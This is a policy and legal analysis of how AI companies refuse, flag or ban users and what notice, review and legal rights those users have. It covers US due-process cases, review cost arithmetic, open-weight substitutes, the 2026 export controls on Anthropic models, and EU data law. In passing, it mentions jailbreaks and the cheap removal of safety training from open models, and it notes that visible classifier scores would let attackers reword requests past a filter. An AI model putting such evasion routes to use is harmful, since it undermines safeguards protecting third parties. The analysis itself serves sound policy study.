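The benefits cases are an imperfect guide. Someone who qualifies for unemployment benefits has a legal right to them and may go hungry without them. An AI user usually has only a contract that leaves the company wide discretion, and she can often switch to another company's model. This suggests that she has a weaker claim to procedure.

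Mistakes in the person's favor also have different consequences. An agency that pays someone who doesn't qualify loses money, while an AI company that approves an attacker may harm people who had no part in the decision. Fadilpašić reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (June 2026) that a novice had used the two tools to breach 14 companies. These differences affect how cautious a company may be while it investigates, but they don't make weak evidence stronger.

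### Two cases about stopping benefits

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how New York City stopped welfare payments. A caseworker first discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that she was ineligible, the city sent her a letter with reasons and gave her seven days to ask a higher official for a review. She could support that request only in writing. She could get a full hearing before an independent state officer only after the payments had stopped.

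The Court held that this was too late. A person with no other income could lose "the very means by which to live" while she waited, and searching for food and shelter would make it harder to fight her case. Before stopping the payments, the city had to let her appear in person, present evidence, question the witnesses against her, and bring a lawyer if she could get one. The person deciding had to give reasons and could not have taken part in the original decision.

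The Court accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people in the meantime and probably never recover the money. Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that some of those people would have lied to get benefits. He also predicted that governments would respond by investigating new applicants exhaustively, so many needy people would wait a long time or never receive anything. An AI company that could not suspend accounts quickly might likewise demand much more proof before approving anyone.

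Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court required less procedure. A state agency had written to tell Eldridge, who received disability benefits, that it thought he was no longer disabled. It gave its reasons and invited him to send more information. He replied that it already had enough evidence of his disability. The government then stopped his benefits without first holding a hearing. He could have had one later, but a decision would probably have taken more than a year.

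The Court ruled 6–2 that this was enough. It weighed three factors, which US courts still use:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far additional or different safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The Court thought a disabled worker would probably need the money less than a welfare recipient, because disability benefits did not depend on poverty and other public assistance was available. It also expected a hearing to add less, since most decisions rested on medical reports, which doctors can explain well in writing. Justice William Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* opinion, called the assumption about need speculative. Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were all sleeping in one bed.

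The Constitution does not generally bind private companies, but the three factors are a sensible way to think about access gates. Eldridge lost his case, but he had received reasons and a chance to answer them before his payments stopped, while the hypothetical security tester received neither before her suspension.

### What the user loses

Critics mostly focus on full bans because a banned user loses access even to ordinary models, while a user whose request is rerouted or whose application is refused can keep working with one.

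The campaign No AI Lockout describes AI as part of daily infrastructure and compares it with public libraries. It asks companies to make bans understandable, review them meaningfully, give banned users access to their data where possible, and define how they can get their accounts back. It does not ask companies to give up safety measures.

In April 2025 the blog Strange Loop Canon described a ban as it happened. The author noticed that ChatGPT's answers had got worse because a smaller model was producing them. Then the answers stopped, the author's software lost its connection to OpenAI, and the conversation history disappeared. The author asked people at OpenAI why, but they didn't know either.

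Losing access to AI models can be like losing a bank account. A bank account is also only a contract, and a bank may have good reason to suspect a customer of laundering money. But a customer who can no longer receive wages or pay rent is harmed far more than one who loses an ordinary service. A person whose livelihood depends on AI models would be in a similar position if no other company would accept her.

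That does not seem to be the usual situation today. Strange Loop Canon's author moved the work to three competing models within a day, though without the old conversations and projects. The bank comparison is therefore strongest for people who lose records they can't replace or who built a product around one company's model. It would apply to many more people if AI companies began sharing lists of banned users.

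### When a review is worth the risk

The second *Mathews* factor requires an estimate of how often the decisions are wrong. Reversal rates are a poor guide because they depend on which decisions are counted. The parties in *Mathews* offered figures from 3.3% to 58.6%.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags:

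1,000 × 0.90 = 900 malicious users

999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 legitimate users

The classifier correctly clears 99% of legitimate users, but only 8.3% of the 10,890 users it flags are malicious.

Now suppose staff review every flagged user, correctly clearing 90% of the legitimate ones and mistakenly clearing 5% of the malicious ones. They restore access to 8,991 legitimate and 45 malicious users, or about 200 legitimate users for each malicious one. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, it is worthwhile unless one wrongful approval does more harm than about 200 wrongful refusals.

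The review also makes the classifier easier to justify. Without it, the company wrongly refuses 9,990 people in order to stop 900, which does more good than harm only if a wrongful approval is at least 11 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. With the review, the company wrongly refuses 999 people and stops 855, so a wrongful approval needs to be only about 1.2 times as harmful.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate of malicious users. In the table, only the number of malicious users varies. The last column shows how many wrongful refusals one wrongful approval must outweigh before the review does more harm than good.

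| Malicious users per million | Users flagged | Malicious share of those flagged | Legitimate users restored | Malicious users released | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,089 | 0.9% | 8,999 | 4 or 5 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,890 | 8.3% | 8,991 | 45 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 18,900 | 48% | 8,910 | 450 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 91% | 8,100 | 4,500 | 1.8 |

A classifier that screens every customer probably belongs nearer the top of the table than a program for people who want to write exploits. So the same review could be clearly worthwhile for ordinary users but too risky for applicants to that program.

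The harm from a wrongful approval is harder to estimate. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs a user $500 and each review costs the company $50. Restoring 8,991 legitimate users saves them about $4.5 million, and the reviews cost about $540,000. The net benefit is about $3.95 million, so the review is worthwhile if the 45 malicious users cause less than about $88,000 of damage each, on average.

Most malicious users might do much less harm than that. But if one in a thousand would cause a $100 million disaster, that alone adds $100,000 to the average harm, and the review is no longer worth its cost. Because rare catastrophes can change the result in this way, companies have good reason to be stricter about the most dangerous biology than about routine security testing.

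Even then, a company can improve the review instead of abolishing it. If only 1% of malicious users fooled its reviewers, they would release nine, and the break-even number would rise from 200 to about 1,000. If malicious users learned what reviewers wanted to see and half got through, the break-even number would fall to 20. Phoning the hospital, using the number on its own website, mostly helps honest applicants, while reading the tester's letter more generously helps forgers as well.

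Companies usually review only the users who appeal, so many wrongly flagged people would stay locked out. Relying on appeals may also change the mix of users reviewed. If malicious users appealed twice as often as legitimate ones, the break-even number would fall from 200 to 100.

### The argument for vetting

Some writers on AI and cybersecurity favor "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. They would promote low-risk tools widely, control who gets riskier ones, and by default limit the most dangerous to a few defenders. Access would depend on the model's abilities, how securely a defender could use it, and how much other people rely on that defender.

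Those who favor checking people as well as requests have a good argument. A tester working for a client and a thief with a forged letter might type the same words, so a classifier given only the request cannot tell them apart. An identity check and a call to the client might distinguish them.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access for AI in general. Anyone could use models meant for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and developers would face registration, identity checks and monitoring that increased with a model's capability. Only vetted organizations could use the most powerful systems, and each use would be traceable to someone accountable.

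A system would go into the highest tier indicated by its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, or its purpose and safety record. Toh and Jain want independent evaluation bodies to define the tiers, whereas AI companies currently write the rules for their own programs. The tiers would determine how much proof applicants need, but someone would still have to decide whether each applicant's proof was good enough.

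Vetting should also affect how a company treats later flags. If its checks keep out most attackers, a smaller share of approved users are malicious, so a flag on any one of them is more likely to be wrong. In the table, when only 100 users per million are malicious, more than 99% of flags are wrong. An approved tester therefore deserves more benefit of the doubt than a stranger who sends the same request, unless there are signs that someone has stolen her account.

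The argument for differential access also makes wrongful refusals look worse. If vetted defenders protect the public, refusing the tester harms the hospital's patients as well as her business, and $500 may be far too low an estimate. The Supreme Court made the related point in *Goldberg* that the state had its own interest in not cutting off eligible people by mistake.

Small firms may suffer most. Advocates of differential access generally expect defenders to have stronger security before they get more capable models, and give priority to organizations that many others depend on. A two-person firm would rank low on both criteria, even if it were the only kind of tester a small hospital could afford.

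### Open-weight models as substitutes

A refused user may be able to turn to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

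In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the lag was six to seven months. The two groups used different tests, so the figures do not show that the lag grew after July. The lag may be shorter on general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models on December 3. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, which matters to a tester whose clients won't accept a Chinese model.

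Open-weight models can already do difficult security work. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Confirming an old flaw in a login page is presumably much easier.

The tester might even prefer such a model because she could run it privately, without details of the hospital's flaw reaching an AI company. It could also be cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 at list prices with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models that performed similarly. But she would have to set the model up herself or find someone to host it, and it might fail at a harder task.

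The Court in *Mathews* treated other sources of income as a reason to require less procedure, because they made the loss less severe. An open-weight model does the same for a tester who is denied access, but attackers can switch to it too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, a nonprofit. Refusals would not be much of an obstacle anyway. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open model for under $200.

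Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that progress in open-weight models has left little point in debating whether to restrict Anthropic's Mythos. This is persuasive for tasks that open models can already do. If an attacker could do 90% of the damage with GLM 5.3, a company weighing the harm of wrongly approving him for a stronger model should count only the other 10%.

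The argument is weaker for new abilities. In April, AISI found unusually large improvements in two closed models and cautioned that its measurements did not predict whether open models would match them. Its researchers regard the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but only defenders with access to the stronger models can use that time fully. The tester might wait about three weeks for Anthropic's two approvals, which would use up roughly a tenth of a six- or seven-month lead.

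### How much procedure each decision needs

Rerouting a single request does little harm, and there are too many requests to review individually. The tester would probably find another way to do the work before anyone looked at hers. She benefits more from a visible label, a simple way to report a mistake, and staff who use those reports to correct the classifier. After a fifth or sixth block in one afternoon, however, she has lost hours of work and may be about to lose her account. A person who read the whole conversation at that point could prevent a much larger mistake than someone who checked only one request.

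A company running a trusted-access program can reasonably withhold the restricted model while it checks an applicant's claims, because waiting doesn't take away any access she already had. If the company granted temporary access, an applicant who lied could use the model before the check was finished. Much of the evidence, such as business registrations and professional certificates, is well suited to written review, as the medical reports were in *Mathews*.

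Her intentions are harder to judge on paper. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court considered written statements a wholly unsatisfactory basis for deciding whether someone was honest. An interview might help, but a confident liar could also do well in one, so confirmation from the client is probably better evidence. The company can leave the burden of proof on her and still let her correct a mistake or supply a missing document. It has less reason to demand extensive proof for defensive work that open models already do well.

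A banned user has the best claim to have a person review her case, because she loses the most. The company may still need to act before that review. The Court in *Goldberg* accepted that officials can sometimes do this when the danger to the public outweighs the private interest.

But an emergency may justify taking away only some of what an account can do. If the company suspects the tester of planning an attack, it could immediately block cybersecurity and biology work but leave her ordinary access and old conversations alone until someone has reviewed the case. Even if the suspicion were correct, help with her invoices would have done little damage in the meantime. A partial block would not work for a stolen account or one used for spam, because ordinary access would be enough to cause harm. The company should then close the whole account immediately, but it could still let the rightful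 owner download her records once she proved her identity.

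## What rights does a refused user have under current law?

In the United States, no general law requires an AI company to give a refused user notice, reasons or an appeal, so her rights depend mostly on her contract with the company. In the European Union, she can usually get a copy of the data the company holds about her. If software alone made a decision that seriously affects her, she can also demand an explanation and human review. Neither US nor EU law gives her a general right to use a restricted AI capability.

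### Why the US Constitution rarely helps

Under the "state-action rule", constitutional due process binds governments and not ordinary companies. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the US Supreme Court gave three situations in which the Constitution can bind a private organization: it performs a job that traditionally only governments have done, the government compels its action, or the government acts jointly with it. The Court held that a nonprofit chosen by New York City to run public-access television channels was still a private actor. Selling access to an AI model is even less like a traditional job of government than running those channels.

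Regulation alone does not amount to compulsion. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), nursing home patients in New York argued that they were entitled to notice and a hearing before the homes moved them to a lower level of care. The state paid for their care, penalized homes for providing more than patients needed, and cut the payments after a move. The Court still ruled against the patients, because the homes and their doctors had made the decisions using their own medical judgment. By the same reasoning, a law that required AI companies to guard against cyberattacks would not make every classifier decision an act of government. The contractors in Michigan differed because they helped run the state's own benefits system.

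A user who satisfied the state-action rule would also have to show that she had lost liberty or property. A benefit can count as property only if she has a legitimate claim to it, not just a hope of receiving it. An applicant to a trusted-access program has little more than a hope. A customer in the middle of a paid subscription has a better argument, although it is weaker if her contract lets the company end the service at its discretion.

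### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two commercial AI models the company had released a few days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The export regulations do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign.

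Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice. If it had already verified every customer's nationality, Americans could have kept their access. But that verification would also have made it much easier for the government to exclude everyone else.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had warned officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anthropic disputed the danger and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Users whom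 Anthropic has banned have made similar complaints about missing details.

The order affected people with no connection to the suspected jailbreak. Legion LegalTech, a California legal software company, had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) describes an open letter in which 54 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that taking the best tools away from defenders was itself dangerous, and asked for an open and scientific process in future.

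Some businesses also had to work out which staff could lawfully use the models. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for indirect uses too, such as a sales tool that passed employees' requests to one of the models. If the restrictions had lasted, many people might have faced nationality checks from their employers as well as from Anthropic.

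On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic said the organizations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5 but remained unavailable, presumably because the government was most worried about a model that anyone could buy.

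Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him referring to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach people the controls were meant to exclude. DW reports that Anthropic had made commitments in return, including to actively look for security problems and address them. The company had restored Fable 5 worldwide by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

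### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule against exports that might help foreign military intelligence. That rule applies only to particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

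It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export. The user receives answers to prompts, but not the model's code or trained parameters. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress was also considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

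The government's best reply may be that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because people can copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). The Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would succeed. The export rules for foreign nationals in the United States exclude finished software, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out its source code.

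No court decided the issue. Legion sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the department's legal powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion dropped the suit after access returned, which made sense for the company but left the department free to make the same legal argument again.

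### Notice and review under export-control law

The department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies a particular company that it needs a license. Export law did not require the department to notify the company's customers. The customers learned what had happened from Anthropic, and could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on June 16.

A company that applies for a license has more protection. If the department intends to refuse, its regulations require it to give the applicant written reasons, as far as national security allows, and 20 days to respond. Anthropic would normally be the applicant, so a customer would depend on Anthropic to apply and then argue her case.

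Under the regulations, anyone "directly and adversely affected" by many kinds of export decision can also appeal within 45 days to the department's under secretary for industry and security. A customer such as Legion might qualify. But the decision stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it. An appeal in this case would have gone to Jeffrey Kessler, a subordinate of the secretary who had signed the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to. The controls ended after 18 days, long before the deadline for an appeal.

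Export control decisions are harder to challenge in court than most federal agency decisions. People usually challenge agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions, but Congress exempted export controls from that part of the act. A customer can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

National security does not remove the right to due process. A presidential order made Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, sell its wind farms near a US Navy site. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Legion could have compared its position with Ralls's, because Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

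However, Ralls owned the property that the president ordered it to sell, while the Commerce Department addressed its order to Anthropic, not Legion. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped paying a nursing home that failed to meet its standards, which meant the residents would have to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. Americans who lost access to Fable 5 were in a similar position. The order directly targeted foreign users, but those outside US territory had even less chance of challenging it, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign citizens there generally have no constitutional rights.

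### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The executive order does not authorize a licensing system or create rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company left off a list of partners cannot use it to demand a reason.

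OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, on the day Lutnick eased the Mythos controls. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such requests were no longer really voluntary, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank frequently criticizes the administration, but the timing supports its argument. It wants any future restriction to come with mandatory disclosure and court review.

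By July the government's role may have grown. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials were deciding which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a transfer of power from the AI companies to the government. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit system would need authority from Congress, which the executive order does not invoke.

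The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. An organization has no way to show that officials misapplied the rules if it cannot read them.

A refused organization might argue that the government pressured the AI company into excluding it. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not threaten companies into punishing someone else's speech. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users lost because they could not trace the removal of their posts to government pressure. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, as AI companies do for refusing customers.

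### Government involvement in Specialized Access

Anthropic and the US government review Specialized Access applications together, which is the strongest example of joint decision-making in the published rules. A refusal could be a government decision if officials can veto an applicant, even though Anthropic sends the email. If officials only advise and Anthropic decides, *Blum* suggests that the decision remains private.

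The applicant cannot tell which of these happened, because the published rules do not explain how the two divide the work. A Freedom of Information Act request might produce some records, but the government can withhold classified material and confidential business information. Even if she proved a veto, she would still need to show that she had lost something the Constitution protects, and she never had the access she applied for.

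### Contracts and consumer protection

Most refused Americans' rights depend more on their contract with the company than on the Constitution. Courts in many states expect a company to use its discretion in good faith, but they are reluctant to use that duty to override terms that clearly allow a refusal. The tester would have a better claim if the company broke a specific promise, for example by suspending her without the warning its terms guaranteed. She might also recover a prepaid balance. Consumer terms often limit damages to a small sum, so a lawsuit over lost work may cost more than the user could recover.

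An AI company might also invoke Section 230, a federal law that has protected social media companies from many lawsuits over banned accounts. The law less clearly protects a company that refuses to provide its own model's answers.

Consumer-protection law is mainly useful against deception. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers or treat them unfairly, but individuals cannot sue under the federal law it enforces. Many states allow private lawsuits under their own laws. In California, a customer who lost money because of a misleading practice can seek repayment and a court order to stop the practice.

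A customer who paid for GPT-5.3-Codex in February and got answers from an older model without being told would have a plausible claim, depending on what the terms disclosed. The tester's claim is weaker because the company told her about the switch. Consumer law could require a company to be honest about its refusals without requiring it to reconsider them. US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but there is no similar rule for AI access.

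### Discrimination by nationality

Section 1981, a federal civil rights law, protects the right to make contracts regardless of race. It also covers some discrimination against non-citizens, although federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether this part binds private companies. The law protects only people within US jurisdiction, so it would not help the Russian passport holder in New Zealand whose account Anthropic suspended in October.

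California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate by national origin, citizenship or immigration status, and entitles a successful plaintiff to at least $4,000 per violation. In *White v. Square* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that someone who visits a company's website intending to use its service, and finds terms that exclude them, can sue without first signing up. But the act protects only people within California, and it allows discrimination by immigration status when federal law requires it. A company that obeyed an export order would therefore have a strong defense.

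An EU rule against geo-blocking may help some EU residents. It generally stops companies from refusing online services to customers because of their nationality or place of residence, unless the law requires the refusal. A Russian citizen living in Germany might be able to use it, but she would need evidence that her passport, rather than something else about her account, caused the suspension.

### State laws on frontier AI

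California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the developers of the most capable models. None gives a refused user a right to notice, reasons or an appeal.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. It protects employees who report dangers, but customers cannot sue under it. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has similar rules on frameworks and incidents. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

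A refused user could benefit indirectly from these laws. If a published framework described how the company checks applicants, she could compare that description with what happened to her and complain to the state attorney general. But the laws are about catastrophic harm. They require developers to report some of the incidents that might follow a wrongful approval, but not wrongful refusals. A company worried about penalties would have a reason to refuse more people.

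### Data protection in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers a refused user the most protection. It covers individuals in the EU whatever their nationality, and it applies to American companies that offer them services. It does not protect companies, so if the tester lived in Germany, she could ask for data about herself, but her firm could not make its own request.

Article 15 lets her obtain a copy of her personal data, normally within a month. For a suspended account, this could include her prompts, the flags on her account and notes that reviewers wrote about her. The right applies to any kind of refusal, even when a person made the decision. The company can hold back some material to protect other people's rights, including trade secrets. This right may be the most useful one for preparing an appeal, because she could find out which requests led to the refusal.

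Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision rests "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the user has explicitly agreed. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the user get a human involved, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles the user to meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision.

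A single rerouted request probably has too little effect to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. A ban that stops someone from earning a living is much more likely to. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied the article to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for suspected fraud, after finding that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in the decisions. A refused application for trusted access falls between these cases, and the outcome would depend largely on whether the applicant needed the restricted model for her work and could find a substitute.

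Companies can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by adding another organization or a nominal reviewer. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave lenders a score that predicted whether people would repay, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. Similarly, if an AI company refused almost everyone who failed an outside identity check, the result of that check might count as the decision. So could a classifier's score that staff almost always followed.

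In February 2025, the court ruled on the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a contract costing about €10 a month, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it could help to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

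Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the customer may see. This procedure could suit access gates well, because an AI company could show a judge how its classifier works without publishing details that would help attackers avoid it. However, the ruling did not involve dangerous capabilities, and an AI company would probably argue that it needs more secrecy than a credit agency does.

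These rights may become weaker under the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Its data proposal would let companies refuse access requests that people make abusively for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might try to use this against someone who wanted evidence for an appeal, although the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a patient could request her records to sue her dentist. The proposal would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make automated refusals easier to justify, but the right to human review would remain.

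### The Digital Services Act and online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has some of the most detailed rules on notice and appeal, but they were written mainly for services that store or publish what users post. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information that users provide. If such a service restricts or suspends a user because her content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must tell her the facts it relied on, the rule it says she broke, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision.

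A chatbot that saves conversations and uploaded files might count as a hosting service, but it mainly generates answers, and the law is unsettled. If it does count, the company would probably have to give the tester the reasons that her suspension notice left out, because it acted on what she had typed. This duty would not cover a failed identity check, because the company would not be refusing her over her content.

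Articles 20 and 21 cover a smaller group called online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public. Small companies are generally exempt. A platform must accept free complaints for at least six months and cannot decide them by automated means alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision does not bind the platform. A private conversation with a chatbot is not public, so these articles would not normally help the tester. They might help someone who had published a custom chatbot in an AI company's public directory. Classifying a chatbot's web search as an online search engine would not by itself give its users these rights. The Digital Omnibus proposals left all three articles unchanged.

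A separate 2019 regulation protects businesses that sell to consumers through online platforms. A platform that restricts or suspends such a business must give reasons, and usually 30 days' notice before ending the whole service. Larger platforms must also have an internal complaint system. The regulation could cover a developer who sells an app through an AI company's marketplace, but not a firm that, like the tester's, only buys access to a model for its own work. The Commission's data proposal would repeal this regulation, although the rules on reasons and complaints would continue until the end of 2032 because other laws refer to them.

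### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act seems relevant to refused users because it lets a person affected by certain AI-assisted decisions demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a human makes the final choice.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems on a specific list. The list includes systems that judge job applicants, students, borrowers and people claiming public benefits, but not systems that decide who may use an AI model. An identity check does not count as a high-risk biometric system if its only purpose is to confirm that someone is who she claims to be. An access gate would therefore usually fall outside Article 86, even if it seriously affected the user's work.

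An amendment to the AI Act, in force since July 27, 2026, also delayed the protection for people who are covered. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems on the list to December 2, 2027. To help people refused access to powerful AI, lawmakers would have to add access gates to the list.

### Rights by type of refusal

| Type of refusal | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or rerouted request | Contract terms; a possible consumer claim if the company hid the switch | Copy of personal data; other rights unlikely |
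| Failed identity check or refused application | No general right to reasons or appeal; discrimination law in some cases | Copy of personal data; explanation and human review if the decision was automated and had a significant effect |
| Suspended or banned account | Contract claim for a broken promise or prepaid money; discrimination law in some cases | The same data rights, with a stronger case for human review; a statement of reasons if the service counts as hosting and acted on the user's content |
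| App removed from an AI marketplace | Contract terms | Reasons and a complaint process; usually 30 days' notice before the platform ends the whole service; access to an outside dispute body in many cases |
| Refusal after joint review with the US government | A possible due process claim if officials controlled the decision and the applicant lost a protected interest | Data rights against the company, for individuals in the EU |
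| Access cut off by a US export order | Reasons for a refused license applicant; appeal to the Commerce Department for those directly affected; limited court review | Data rights against the company; no EU appeal against the US order |

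## What should a refused user be told?

The law leaves AI companies largely free to decide how much they explain. The company that suspended the hypothetical security tester told her only that she had broken its usage policy and could appeal. It could have disclosed four kinds of information:

- that a restriction exists, such as a suspension or a switch to a fallback model;
- the rule it applied, for example a ban on writing exploits for a system without the owner's permission;
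- the facts it relied on, such as which requests she sent and when;
- how the detector works, including the features it looks for, the scores it gives and the threshold for action.

The tester cannot contest a restriction she doesn't know about. She also needs to know which rule the company applied, because the rule determines which evidence matters. If the company forbids unauthorized testing, she can respond with the hospital's letter. If it forbids all exploit writing outside its trusted-access program, the letter won't help and she should apply to the program. Knowing the facts the company relied on lets her correct mistakes, for example by pointing out that her business partner sent the requests. The detector's details would help her much less, since knowing that her request scored 0.91 would not help her prove that the hospital had hired her.

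An attacker needs nearly the opposite. He knows what he asked for and usually knows that the rules forbid it. But if he could see the scores, he could tell after each rewording whether he was getting closer to passing. With a plain refusal, he learns only that he failed.

Facts are the hardest category, because some come from the user and some do not. If the company blocked each request openly at the time, an attacker learns almost nothing new from a suspension notice that lists those requests. Other facts may come from an informant or from links between accounts. Disclosing those could endanger the informant or show a criminal group which of its accounts the company had missed. A group could also learn more by comparing notices from hundreds of accounts than it could from any single notice. A company should therefore normally disclose the user's own conduct and decide case by case about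 information from other sources.

Sometimes the detector itself is faulty, and the facts of one person's case may not be enough to find the fault. This happened when two US states used formulas to decide how much care disabled people received.

### Medicaid formulas in Arkansas and Idaho

Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people at home. Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of care each person received. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead, which sorted people into groups by need. The state's Department of Human Services says federal officials had approved its care program on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. Seven recipients sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas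 Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favor.

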